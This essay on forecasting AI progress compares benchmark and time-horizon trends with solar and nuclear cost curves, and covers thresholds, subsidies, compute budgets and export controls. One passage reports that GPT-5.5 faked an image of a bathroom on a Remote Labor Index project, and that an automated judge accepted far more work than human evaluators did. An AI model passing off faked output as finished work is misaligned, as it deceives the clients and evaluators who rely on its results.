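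Researchers' forecasts can improve with feedback. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, up from 7%, and 57% on MMLU, up from 44%. The results were 50% and 68%. Steinhardt himself had expected an even lower MATH score. A year later he forecast both scores again, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, close to the middle. Superforecasters, however, kept underestimating benchmark progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

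### Forecasters who followed the trend

Steinhardt's contest doesn't show that a trend line would have done better. When researchers introduced MATH in 2021, they wrote that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if the trend continued. Someone who extended that trend would also have forecast a score far below 50%.

Cotra, whose 2020 model had assumed far too little algorithmic progress, started her January 2026 forecast from the trend in time horizons. The longest 50% time horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She thought growth might have sped up, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than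 about 40.

By 5 March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026; also posted on a forum under her blog's name, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with ten months left in the year. She didn't take this noisy estimate literally, but the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 test tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. She guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure them.

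Both of her forecasts are close to extrapolations of METR's data. The table starts from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.9 hours in late November 2025 and extends METR's trends to the end of 2026.

| Trend measured from | Original tasks | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 26 hours | 41 hours |
| 2024 | 62 hours | 110 hours |

Her forecast of 24 hours is near the trend since 2023 on the original tasks, and her later guess is near the trend since 2024 on the second suite. If she had been advised to trust the trend, she would still have had to choose which trend to use.

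By November 2026, recent models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, her January median was too low by less than a factor of two and her March guess was too high by more than a factor of two, though a few weeks of the year were left. The comparison is loose because Kinniment and colleagues used a new set of tasks.

A wider comparison supports the claim that most forecasters were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these company heads promised within six months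 would take six to 18 months. He also checked his own March 2025 article on what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and found that its figures, like the experts' forecasts, were too low.

Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at a little over two hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. There was no large jump, and the trend was a better guide than the arguments for much faster progress.

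*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for AI progress from 2025 to 2027, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. Naam finds a much larger gap for research work inside companies, where the scenario's time horizons are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google report.

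The same organisation's forecasters later underestimated progress in AI coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected. Their overestimate for 2025 therefore did not justify lowering every later forecast by a third.

Premise 4 holds for most broad groups of experts and superforecasters on recent AI benchmarks, and probably for mathematics. The 2016 researchers and the AI Digest's readers, however, were close on many questions. Someone using a LEAP forecast of a benchmark score has good reason to expect the actual score to be higher. That correction is based on the panel's own errors and doesn't require a trend line.

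There is much less evidence that trends beat experts on AI. METR's trends look more accurate so far than LEAP's forecasts of time horizons, and extending past scores would probably have improved forecasts for Cybench. But respondents who extended past revenue growth gave forecasts that were far too low, and the historical rate was almost useless for open mathematics problems. In most of these cases nobody recorded a trend forecast in advance, so a critic can choose a trend line that fits after seeing the result.

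*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Organisers could enter a trend rule in the same tournaments if they fixed its data, starting date and scale before forecasting began. They would also have to score it on AI questions alone, which the published comparison from the 2022 tournament did not do.

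## Thresholds between a trend and its consequences

A trend changes things for a company or a worker when it crosses a level that matters to them, so predicting when that will happen takes more than a correct forecast of the trend. Crossing a cost threshold makes something that already works cheap enough to buy, while crossing a capability threshold makes a system reliable enough to do a job for which it previously failed too often to be of much use.

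A solar panel that costs twice the competitive price makes the same electricity as a cheap one, so people with no better source of power, such as satellite operators, will still buy it. Those early sales pay for more production, and costs keep falling. An AI model that gets an essential step wrong in most attempts may not have even a niche market, because a free model can still cost more to use than it saves.

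### When a lower price does not help

The price of a finished task shows why. Suppose each attempt costs a, someone's time to check it costs c, and attempts succeed independently with probability p. A finished job then costs (a + c)/p on average. If a person would charge H for the job, the model saves money only when each attempt costs less than

highest worthwhile price = pH − c

Suppose a person does a job for $60, and checking a model's attempt at it costs $15. At an 80% success rate, the user can pay up to $33 per attempt without losing money, and at 50% up to $15. At 25% the user breaks even only if the model is free, and at 20% the user loses $3 per attempt even then. The capability threshold for this job is the cost of checking divided by the cost of the person (c/H), or 25%, and below it cheaper tokens don't make the model worth using.

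The threshold varies by job. Software can check a formal proof cheaply, so even a low success rate can be valuable in mathematics. OpenAI's model solved fewer than one in ten of the major open problems it tried, which was still a remarkable result. The threshold is much higher where nobody can catch mistakes in time. If an undetected mistake does damage D, the model is worth using unchecked only when the success rate p is above D/(D + H). That is 91% if a mistake costs ten times as much as the job, and 99% if it costs a hundred times as much.

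The formula also assumes that failures are random, so another try might work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives reason to doubt this. It reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects with a budget of $150 for each. If its failures were random, a user could retry until the result was acceptable, at an average cost of at most about $950. But current models can't do some work, such as transcribing music, however many times they try.

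Cheaper checking would lower the threshold, but it isn't available yet for this kind of work. The centre calibrated an automated judge on older models, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

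### The thresholds that solar had

Defenders of the analogy can reply that solar had thresholds too. One was grid parity, when solar electricity costs no more than grid electricity. Another was storage, since panels produce nothing at night.

Grid parity is a cost threshold, and forecasters could estimate when solar would reach it. With costs falling 11% a year, a panel at twice the competitive price becomes competitive in about six years. Solar reached parity at different times in different places because sunshine and electricity prices vary, so the market grew gradually.

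Storage is a better objection, because panels alone can't supply power at night, however cheap they get. That looks like a capability threshold, but batteries were already on sale, so an analyst could add their price to the price of panels and extrapolate both. Although forecasts of battery prices turned out to be badly wrong, forecasters at least knew which price to predict. When no AI model can do a job, nobody knows what the missing part is or what it will cost.

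### How long until a task is cheap enough

AI has cost thresholds as well, and the calculation is the same as for solar:

years to threshold = ln(price now / target price) / ln(factor by which the price falls each year)

In an example for Epoch AI, Denain described a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, such as making a perfect copy of the web interface for a complex economic model. The table shows how long the cost would take to fall to $500, and how much longer it would take to fall to $250.

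| Yearly fall in price | Years to reach $500 | Extra years to reach $250 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.7-fold | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The last row uses the slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for easy science questions. At solar's 11% a year, the same hundredfold fall would take about 40 years. The rate matters much more than the exact target, and the rate may not stay constant. If the price fell tenfold in the first year and threefold each year after that, the job would cost $500 after 3.1 years instead of two.

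At recent rates, then, a high initial price delays most uses of AI by a few years. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute allows a comparison of this delay with uncertainty about capability. The institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the survey's definition, which sets thresholds for both capability and cost, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

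If the first system to pass the capability test cost 100 times as much as human labour, it would meet the cost condition in 1.3 years if prices fell tenfold a year, or in 2.7 years if they fell threefold a year. Assuming that a system meets both conditions before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. Unless the experts expect prices to fall far more slowly than they have so far, most of that 26-year range must come from uncertainty about when AI will reach the capability threshold.

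### Tasks that no model can do

The formula needs a price now, and a task that no model can do doesn't have one, so there is nothing to extrapolate.

Extrapolating the success rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model fails all of 100 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate of 3% or of 0.01%. If the odds of success tripled every year, the model would reach 50% in about three years in the first case and more than eight in the second. A forecaster can't tell from the 100 failures which case is real, or whether the odds are rising at all.

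Ege Erdil made a broader version of this argument in March 2025, in the Epoch AI essay that recommended reasoning from first principles for such tasks. He thinks people who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as a better and cheaper version of present AI. In 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over work for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Later in the decade, when the field was training systems mainly to classify and predict, economists described AI as a "prediction machine". In 2016, Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

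Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied three figures: the share of work exposed to AI (20%), the share of that work worth automating (23%), and the saving from automating it (about 15%). Erdil accepts the result as reasonable for a technology that stays "LLMs, but better", though he objects that it holds the list of tasks fixed for a decade.

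His alternative starts from the brain, which proves that a machine of a certain size can do the work. By his estimates, matching a person on a mental task should take no more than 10^15 operations per second to run the system, 10^24 operations to train it, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers already had the first three for most tasks. For the algorithm, he takes 10^45 operations as an upper limit on the search that evolution carried out. He assumes that the search developers need is equally likely to end at any order of magnitude between what they had already spent, at most about 10^30, and that limit. If their cumulative computation grew 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then would be

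3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then adds that the real figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. Starting the search at 10^26, his lower figure for computation already used, gives 16% instead of 20%. The starting point matters much less than the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which reflects ignorance rather than a finding about algorithms.

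The mathematics results of 2026 are a good test of his argument. When he wrote, models could solve many competition problems but no famous open ones. He predicted that scientific reasoning would be among the earlier abilities to reach human level, because people are much less efficient at it than at seeing and moving. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that even after that autumn's AI breakthroughs, bettors still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and one leading mathematician expected none before 2050. The proof came within weeks. Betting questions like this sometimes require a journal to publish the proof, but that can't explain a nine-year gap between the forecast and the proof.

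So Erdil was right that people who judge by what AI has already done can be far off in predicting a new ability. But models were clearly improving very fast at mathematics, and had saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath 14 months after its launch. Forecasters could see this trend, but they didn't know the threshold score a model would need before it could help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

First-principles reasoning wouldn't have given that score either, and its record is mixed. Moravec's first date for human-level AI was too early, while Cotra assumed far too little algorithmic progress in her biological anchors forecast. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected faster progress in robotics than they got, but surprises of this kind get less attention because a robot's continued inability to do a task isn't news. For tasks that no model can do, the evidence supports widening the range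 of dates in both directions more than it supports making every date earlier.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Forecasters can extrapolate progress on tasks that models sometimes complete, but the date they predict depends on the success rate they require. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's results for GPT-5. GPT-5's time horizon was two hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%.

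Those two figures determine the curve that METR fits, so one can calculate the horizon at other success rates. One can then estimate how long it would be before later models could handle tasks of two hours and 17 minutes at each rate. The table uses the doubling times that METR (2026) measured on its original tasks, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, and assumes that horizons grow equally fast at every success rate.

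| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Delay after GPT-5, doubling every 165 days | Delay, doubling every 109 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | none | none |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 13 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 months | 14 months |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 28 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 44 months | 29 months |

A user who can easily catch mistakes might need only the first row, while one who needs a 99% success rate would have to wait two and a half to nearly four years longer for the same model family to improve enough. The later rows are rough because they extend the fitted curve to success rates that METR's tasks can barely measure. Models also fail some very easy tasks for reasons unrelated to the tasks' length.

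METR's results partly test the table's 80% row. On its second task suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. About eight months later, an early version of Claude Mythos had an 80% horizon of 186 minutes. The 80% horizon had nearly caught up, so the delay was close to the table's faster estimate. This was quicker than one might expect from Nguyen and Fithian, who found tenfold steps harder for tasks longer than half an hour, but a single noisy measurement isn't enough to settle the question.

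The choice of success rate also explains how people can disagree about whether AI does a day's work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark at a 50% success rate in February 2026. That spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that AI would pass the same mark at an 80% success rate in 2030.

### Open-ended work

METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, but much paid work doesn't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their first tests had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

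Other tests had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work at Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

OpenAI's reports on its own research show how much the wording of a threshold matters. In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.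 Both reports can be true, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than half of those that take two to four hours.

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a simple division between verifiable and open-ended work. People judge its projects by the standards of a paying client, and the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. Although some of the increase may reflect better software around the models and larger budgets, models are clearly improving at work that no program can grade.

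Whether the gap is growing depends on the scale. In percentage points per month, scores on the Remote Labor Index rose a quarter as fast as scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Measured by the odds of success, they rose about half as fast, and measured by proportional growth, slightly faster. The forecast depends on the scale too. If the best Remote Labor Index score keeps gaining the same number of points each month, it will reach 50% about 21 months after Fable 5's result. If the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, it will get there in seven months. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index's projects doesn't fall as they take humans longer, so forecasters can't use METR's time horizons to choose between these dates.

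### From capability to effects

Kapoor and colleagues' second claim is that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capability will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that discovery takes four years and trials take eight. Even an AI that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the process by only a third. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether testing can become faster too, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

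*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in safety-critical fields, technologies spread decades after they are invented. Mollick describes a similar lag in companies, which face fewer obstacles than hospitals. In almost every firm he talks to, he says, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company as a whole has not improved to match. The teams finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people, then run into disputes with legal, marketing and sales departments over who decides what.

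These are anecdotes from executives rather than measurements, and they can support either side. If three people can do the work of a department, a new company can organise itself around such teams from the start, and its older competitors may not have decades to adapt.

Some effects of AI hardly depend on institutions. A proof is complete once someone has checked it, whether or not universities have changed how they work. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt AI, since the people who build the models are the first to use them. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, most of the speed-up METR estimated there probably came from AI doing AI research, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. OpenAI, by contrast, expects its overall research progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments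 suggests, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

A speed-up inside AI companies would make capability trends steeper without removing the delays in hospitals or courts. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that his framework could fail if AI began to improve itself in a way that broke with past progress, but he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, job forecasts should extrapolate how quickly employers reorganise, though no data series on this is as good as those for chips or test scores.

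## How policy and investment change the trend

Governments paid for much of the production that made solar power cheap, so the trend that forecasters extrapolate is partly a result of policy. Premise 3 is that the causes of the energy trends have counterparts in AI. In AI, the counterpart to government funding for solar has largely been private investment, which investors have not promised to continue.

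### Subsidies for solar panels

Germany's main policy was the feed-in tariff, which fixed the price of solar electricity for 20 years from installation. This price was well above the market price, and consumers paid the difference through a surcharge on their bills. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) shows how closely panel purchases followed such tariffs. German sales fell after the government lowered the tariff in 2012, even though panels were still getting cheaper. In Japan, sales rose sharply once the government introduced a tariff after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

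Gerarden also fitted a model of competing manufacturers to sales from 2010 to 2015, then removed the subsidies. Without them, people would have installed 51% less solar capacity, even if panels had been just as good and as cheap to make. But lower sales would also have given manufacturers less reason to improve their panels, and including that effect increases the drop to 78%. German subsidies spurred innovation that led to extra solar capacity, 86% of it outside Germany.

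Wright's law implies that costs fall less when manufacturers produce less. Suppose manufacturers had made 25 units before 2010 and made 200 more by the end of 2015, roughly solar's actual proportions. At a learning rate of 20%, cost would fall by 51%. If they made 78% fewer units in those six years, it would fall by only 28%. A forecaster who knew the learning rate in 2010 still had to guess what governments would do, because their policies affected how much was produced.

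China supported solar manufacturers before it supported buyers. *How solar developed from the bottom up in China*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes an export industry that grew with help from local governments. When European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, Beijing created a domestic market to save the industry. Production kept growing because of that intervention, which nobody could have predicted from the cost data.

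Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, estimate the effect of the local support. They found 78 solar subsidies in 43 of China's 358 city-regions and compared each of those places with similar ones that never adopted any. Patenting rose 64% in the subsidized places. Using a model of the Chinese economy, they attribute half of the fall in solar prices between 2004 and 2020 to these policies.

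"Half" of a price decline is ambiguous when prices fall this far. Panel prices dropped 91% between 2004 and 2019, so a panel that cost $100 in 2004 would have cost $9 in 2019. If only half of that decline had happened, the panel would have cost about $55 if the decline is measured in dollars, or $30 if it is measured on a logarithmic scale.

The choice of scale matters even more for Baumgärtner and Farmer's claim that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the fall in solar costs since 1957. They estimate that costs fell 10,000-fold over the whole period, including tenfold since 2006, and credit China with about half of the fall since 2006. They calculate the percentage in dollars, and nearly all of the dollar decline happened in the early decades, when solar was extremely expensive. Measured this way, the entire fall since 2006 is less than 0.1% of the total. On the logarithmic scale that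 forecasters extrapolate, China's share is about an eighth.

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) covers an earlier period, from 1980 to 2012, when module costs fell from $29 to $1.08 per watt. It expresses cost as an equation in physical quantities such as efficiency, silicon use and factory size, then calculates how much each contributed to the decline. It attributes about 60% of the decline to policies that enlarged the market. That figure assumes that private companies, responding to the larger market, produced half of the gains from research. If they had produced none, the figure would be about a third.

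Kavlak and colleagues also found that learning by doing, defined narrowly as improvement through routine production, contributed little to the decline in solar panel costs. Larger factories accounted for 36% of the decline after 2001, as the typical plant grew from 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000. Cumulative production in Wright's law is therefore a proxy for several things that tend to grow with it, including factory size and research budgets.

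These studies leave little doubt that subsidies made solar costs fall faster. The size of the effect is much less certain, because each estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without them.

### Does production lower costs?

A subsidy that raises production lowers cost only to the extent that production causes cost to fall. The causation can run both ways, which two equations make clear:

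r = h + b × g

g = d + ε × r

Here r is the rate at which cost falls and g is the growth rate of cumulative production, both in logarithms. The term h is progress that would happen anyway, and b is the exponent in Wright's law. In the second equation, d is demand growth from causes other than price, and ε is how strongly buyers respond to lower prices.

Over the long run, solar costs have fallen at a rate of r = 0.121 while production has grown at a rate of g = 0.318. Production growth could explain the entire cost decline (b = 0.38, h = 0). The figures fit equally well if production has no effect on cost (b = 0, h = 0.121) and falling prices increase demand (ε = 2, d = 0.076). In both cases, plotting cost against cumulative production gives a learning rate of 23%.

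The difference appears only when production growth changes. The table shows the cost after ten years as a share of today's cost, for three growth rates of cumulative production.

| Cause of the past decline | 17% growth a year | 37% (as before) | 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production only | 55% | 30% | 16% |
| Production and time equally | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Time only | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Researchers need a case in which production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to price to separate the causes. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American arms production in the Second World War, the evidence Roser cites. Orders rose and then fell, so production did not simply grow with time. The data include 152 monthly series on labour productivity and unit costs for more than 500 products. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, a typical case,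 peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

They concluded that production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally, and they kept that conclusion in the 2022 journal version. Our World in Data presents the same research as showing that experience drove prices down, which is a stronger claim than theirs.

The split is also an average over products that differed a lot. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier study of Seattle's B-17 bomber factory, where productivity stopped growing once production was scaled down, though they did not find this pattern in general. Their method could also attribute gains to time that production had caused, if one factory learned from another's work. It is fairly well established that production lowers the cost of manufactured goods, but nobody has run the equivalent test on solar,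 so the middle row of the table is only a reasonable guess.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors became more expensive as the United States and France built more of them. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least twofold in France. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

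Researchers disagree about how general the rise in nuclear construction costs was. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and argued that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, answered that costs in the same data rose almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards. The exception was South Korea, where the figures came from the national utility and nobody had audited them independently. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, accused their critics of confusing several measures of cost.

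Part of the disagreement is about interest. Lovering and colleagues used overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, as if the plant were built overnight. Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. If a builder spends evenly and borrows at 7%, interest adds 11% to the cost over four years and 61% over fourteen. The longer construction time would make a plant 45% more expensive even if its overnight cost stayed the same.

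Regulation is the best-known explanation for rising nuclear costs. American costs rose especially sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which led to stricter rules. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, but note that 40% of American plant cancellations came before it. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. Indirect costs, such as engineering work away from the site, accounted for 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987. In recent projects, labour productivity was as low as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected. According to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, changes in safety rules explain only some of the overruns.

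Koomey and colleagues put more weight on how companies make the product. Factories produce solar panels by the million, while crews build each reactor on site, and building bigger reactors has lowered costs much less than making more panels has. Liu and colleagues attribute China's record on reactor costs to stable rules, cheap state finance and domestic suppliers, who make some parts for half the price of imports. But even in China, experience did not keep lowering costs, which stayed flat while the country built most of its 58 reactors.

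Policy feedback can raise a technology's costs as it spreads. In nuclear power, more reactors in operation reveal more hazards, and regulators respond with rules that make the next reactor more expensive. This is a counterexample to Goff's claim, in a newsletter on learning curves, that there is no plausible way for building more of something to raise its price. Goff concludes from that claim that other factors must be at work in nuclear power. It is well established that policy feedback raised nuclear costs, but not how much of the total increase it caused.

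The same feedback could affect AI if wider use led to more accidents and then to stricter rules. AI also relies on both kinds of production, since factories make the chips and crews build the data centres on site.

### How long AI spending can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, so compute per dollar grows about 1.43-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, rising spending therefore accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute. If spending stopped rising, a thousandfold increase in training compute would take about 19 years instead of 4.3.

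Growth in spending has to run into a budget at some point. The time left is

years to limit = ln(limit / cost today) / ln(3.5)

The table uses two assumed costs for the largest training run in 2026.

| Limit on the cost of one run | Years, starting at $1 billion | Years, starting at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| $100 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| A year of Nvidia's sales at the latest quarterly rate ($463 billion) | 4.9 | 3.6 |
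| World economic output (about $115 trillion) | 9.3 | 8.0 |

A tenfold error in either the starting cost or the limit moves these dates by only 1.8 years. Epoch AI expects the trends to continue through 2030. On the table's assumptions, the largest run would cost $150 billion or $750 billion in 2030. The richest companies could conceivably pay the lower figure if their revenue keeps growing quickly, but the higher figure exceeds Nvidia's current annual sales.

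Chip supply also limits how fast training compute can grow. New computing capacity was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but now grows 2.5-fold a year. Over three years, it would grow 216-fold at the 2023 rate but only 16-fold at the current one. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so the share of new chips that the largest run needs doubles every year. If the largest run uses 5% of new chips today, then in a little over four years the largest run would need all of them. Counting older chips as well adds less than a year.

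Construction plans support the same conclusion. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects one of Meta's to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Because sites of this size take about two years to build, plans are fairly good evidence of what will exist by then. Companies can still train one model across several sites, or for longer, so the computation used to train a model could grow faster than the largest site.

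Baumgärtner and Farmer's remark that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036 at their current growth is the same sort of calculation. It gives a date by which growth must have slowed, but growth may slow much earlier. A slowdown would matter less for solar than for AI. Under Wright's law, it would raise their 2050 cost forecast for solar by less than a factor of two. If AI spending levelled off, the largest training run after four years would be 150 times smaller than the trend predicts.

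Algorithmic progress has recently been about threefold a year. Together with cheaper chips, it would still raise effective compute about fourfold a year, so models would not become 150 times less capable. But researchers need computing power to find better methods, so algorithmic progress might slow too.

So far, investment has made AI's inputs grow faster than falling costs alone would have. This growth will almost certainly slow, since no budget can rise 3.5-fold a year for long, but it's uncertain when it will slow and how that will affect capability. Investors can also pull out faster than governments could withdraw from a 20-year tariff.

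### Export controls and removed capabilities

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, changing the rules several times. A simple calculation shows what such a restriction could do. If it leaves a country's developers with 1/k of the training compute available elsewhere, and compute grows by a factor G each year, they trail by

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(G)

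A restriction that cuts compute to a fifth causes a one-year delay if compute grows fivefold a year. If spending levelled off and compute grew only 1.43-fold a year, the same restriction would cause a delay of 4.5 years. A constant disadvantage postpones the trend without changing its slope, and the delay is longer when growth is slower.

The effect of export controls on chips is hard to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If compute were all that mattered, that gap would correspond to a 1.5-fold difference in training compute. But developers can rent chips abroad, find more efficient methods or train on the outputs of stronger models. Nobody knows how far behind Moonshot would be without the controls.

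Export controls can also create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers, whose costs may then fall as they produce more. In the short run, the controls very probably delay Chinese developers, though it is unknown for how long. In the long run, they could either hold those developers back or help them.

Developers can also change a trend by leaving material out of a model's training. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. The removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain in percentage points, or about a quarter measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, so a forecaster who had extrapolated a large rise would still have been right.

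This is direct evidence that a developer can deliberately lower a particular ability, though it comes from one model and one test. The effect may not last, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and could train it on the missing material.

When a company keeps its best model private, published scores stop rising while the company's AI capabilities keep improving. Anyone who fits a curve to public results could then mistake a decision about release for a limit of the technology. But forecasters can't safely assume that companies will show restraint. The AI Digest's readers forecast too low a score on Cybench partly because they expected restraint.

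### Forecasts that provoke a response

Moonshot acted because it expected misuse. If a forecast of danger leads people to prevent the danger, the forecast will look wrong afterwards, even if it was a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The IEA makes a similar argument in defense of its solar scenarios.

Forecasters can try to allow for the response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident has a 40% chance if nobody prepares, and that preparation grows with the published probability p, so that the actual chance becomes

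q = 0.40 × (1 − 0.75p)

If forecasters publish a 40% chance, people prepare and the actual chance falls to 28%. If they then publish 28%, people prepare less and it rises to about 32%. The forecast matches the actual chance only at about 31%. In this example, publishing a warning makes it less accurate but cannot eliminate the danger, because people who saw no danger would stop preparing.

The response in a real case could be much weaker or stronger, and it may come too late. Forecasts of danger are more likely than forecasts of capability to prompt actions that make them wrong. For example, a company may restrict access to a model that is good at hacking, which lowers the risk of an attack without lowering the model's scores on capability tests.

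Forecasts of rapid progress can have the opposite effect by attracting investment. Governments supported solar partly because they expected it to get cheaper, and investors fund larger training runs partly because they expect better models. Both kinds of feedback are plausible, and Moonshot's decision is an example of the first. But nobody has measured how much published forecasts have affected AI development, so there is no good basis for adjusting a trend line by a particular amount.

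### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike solar panels, AI models increasingly help to develop better models. If this feedback is strong enough, progress could accelerate even with a fixed supply of chips.

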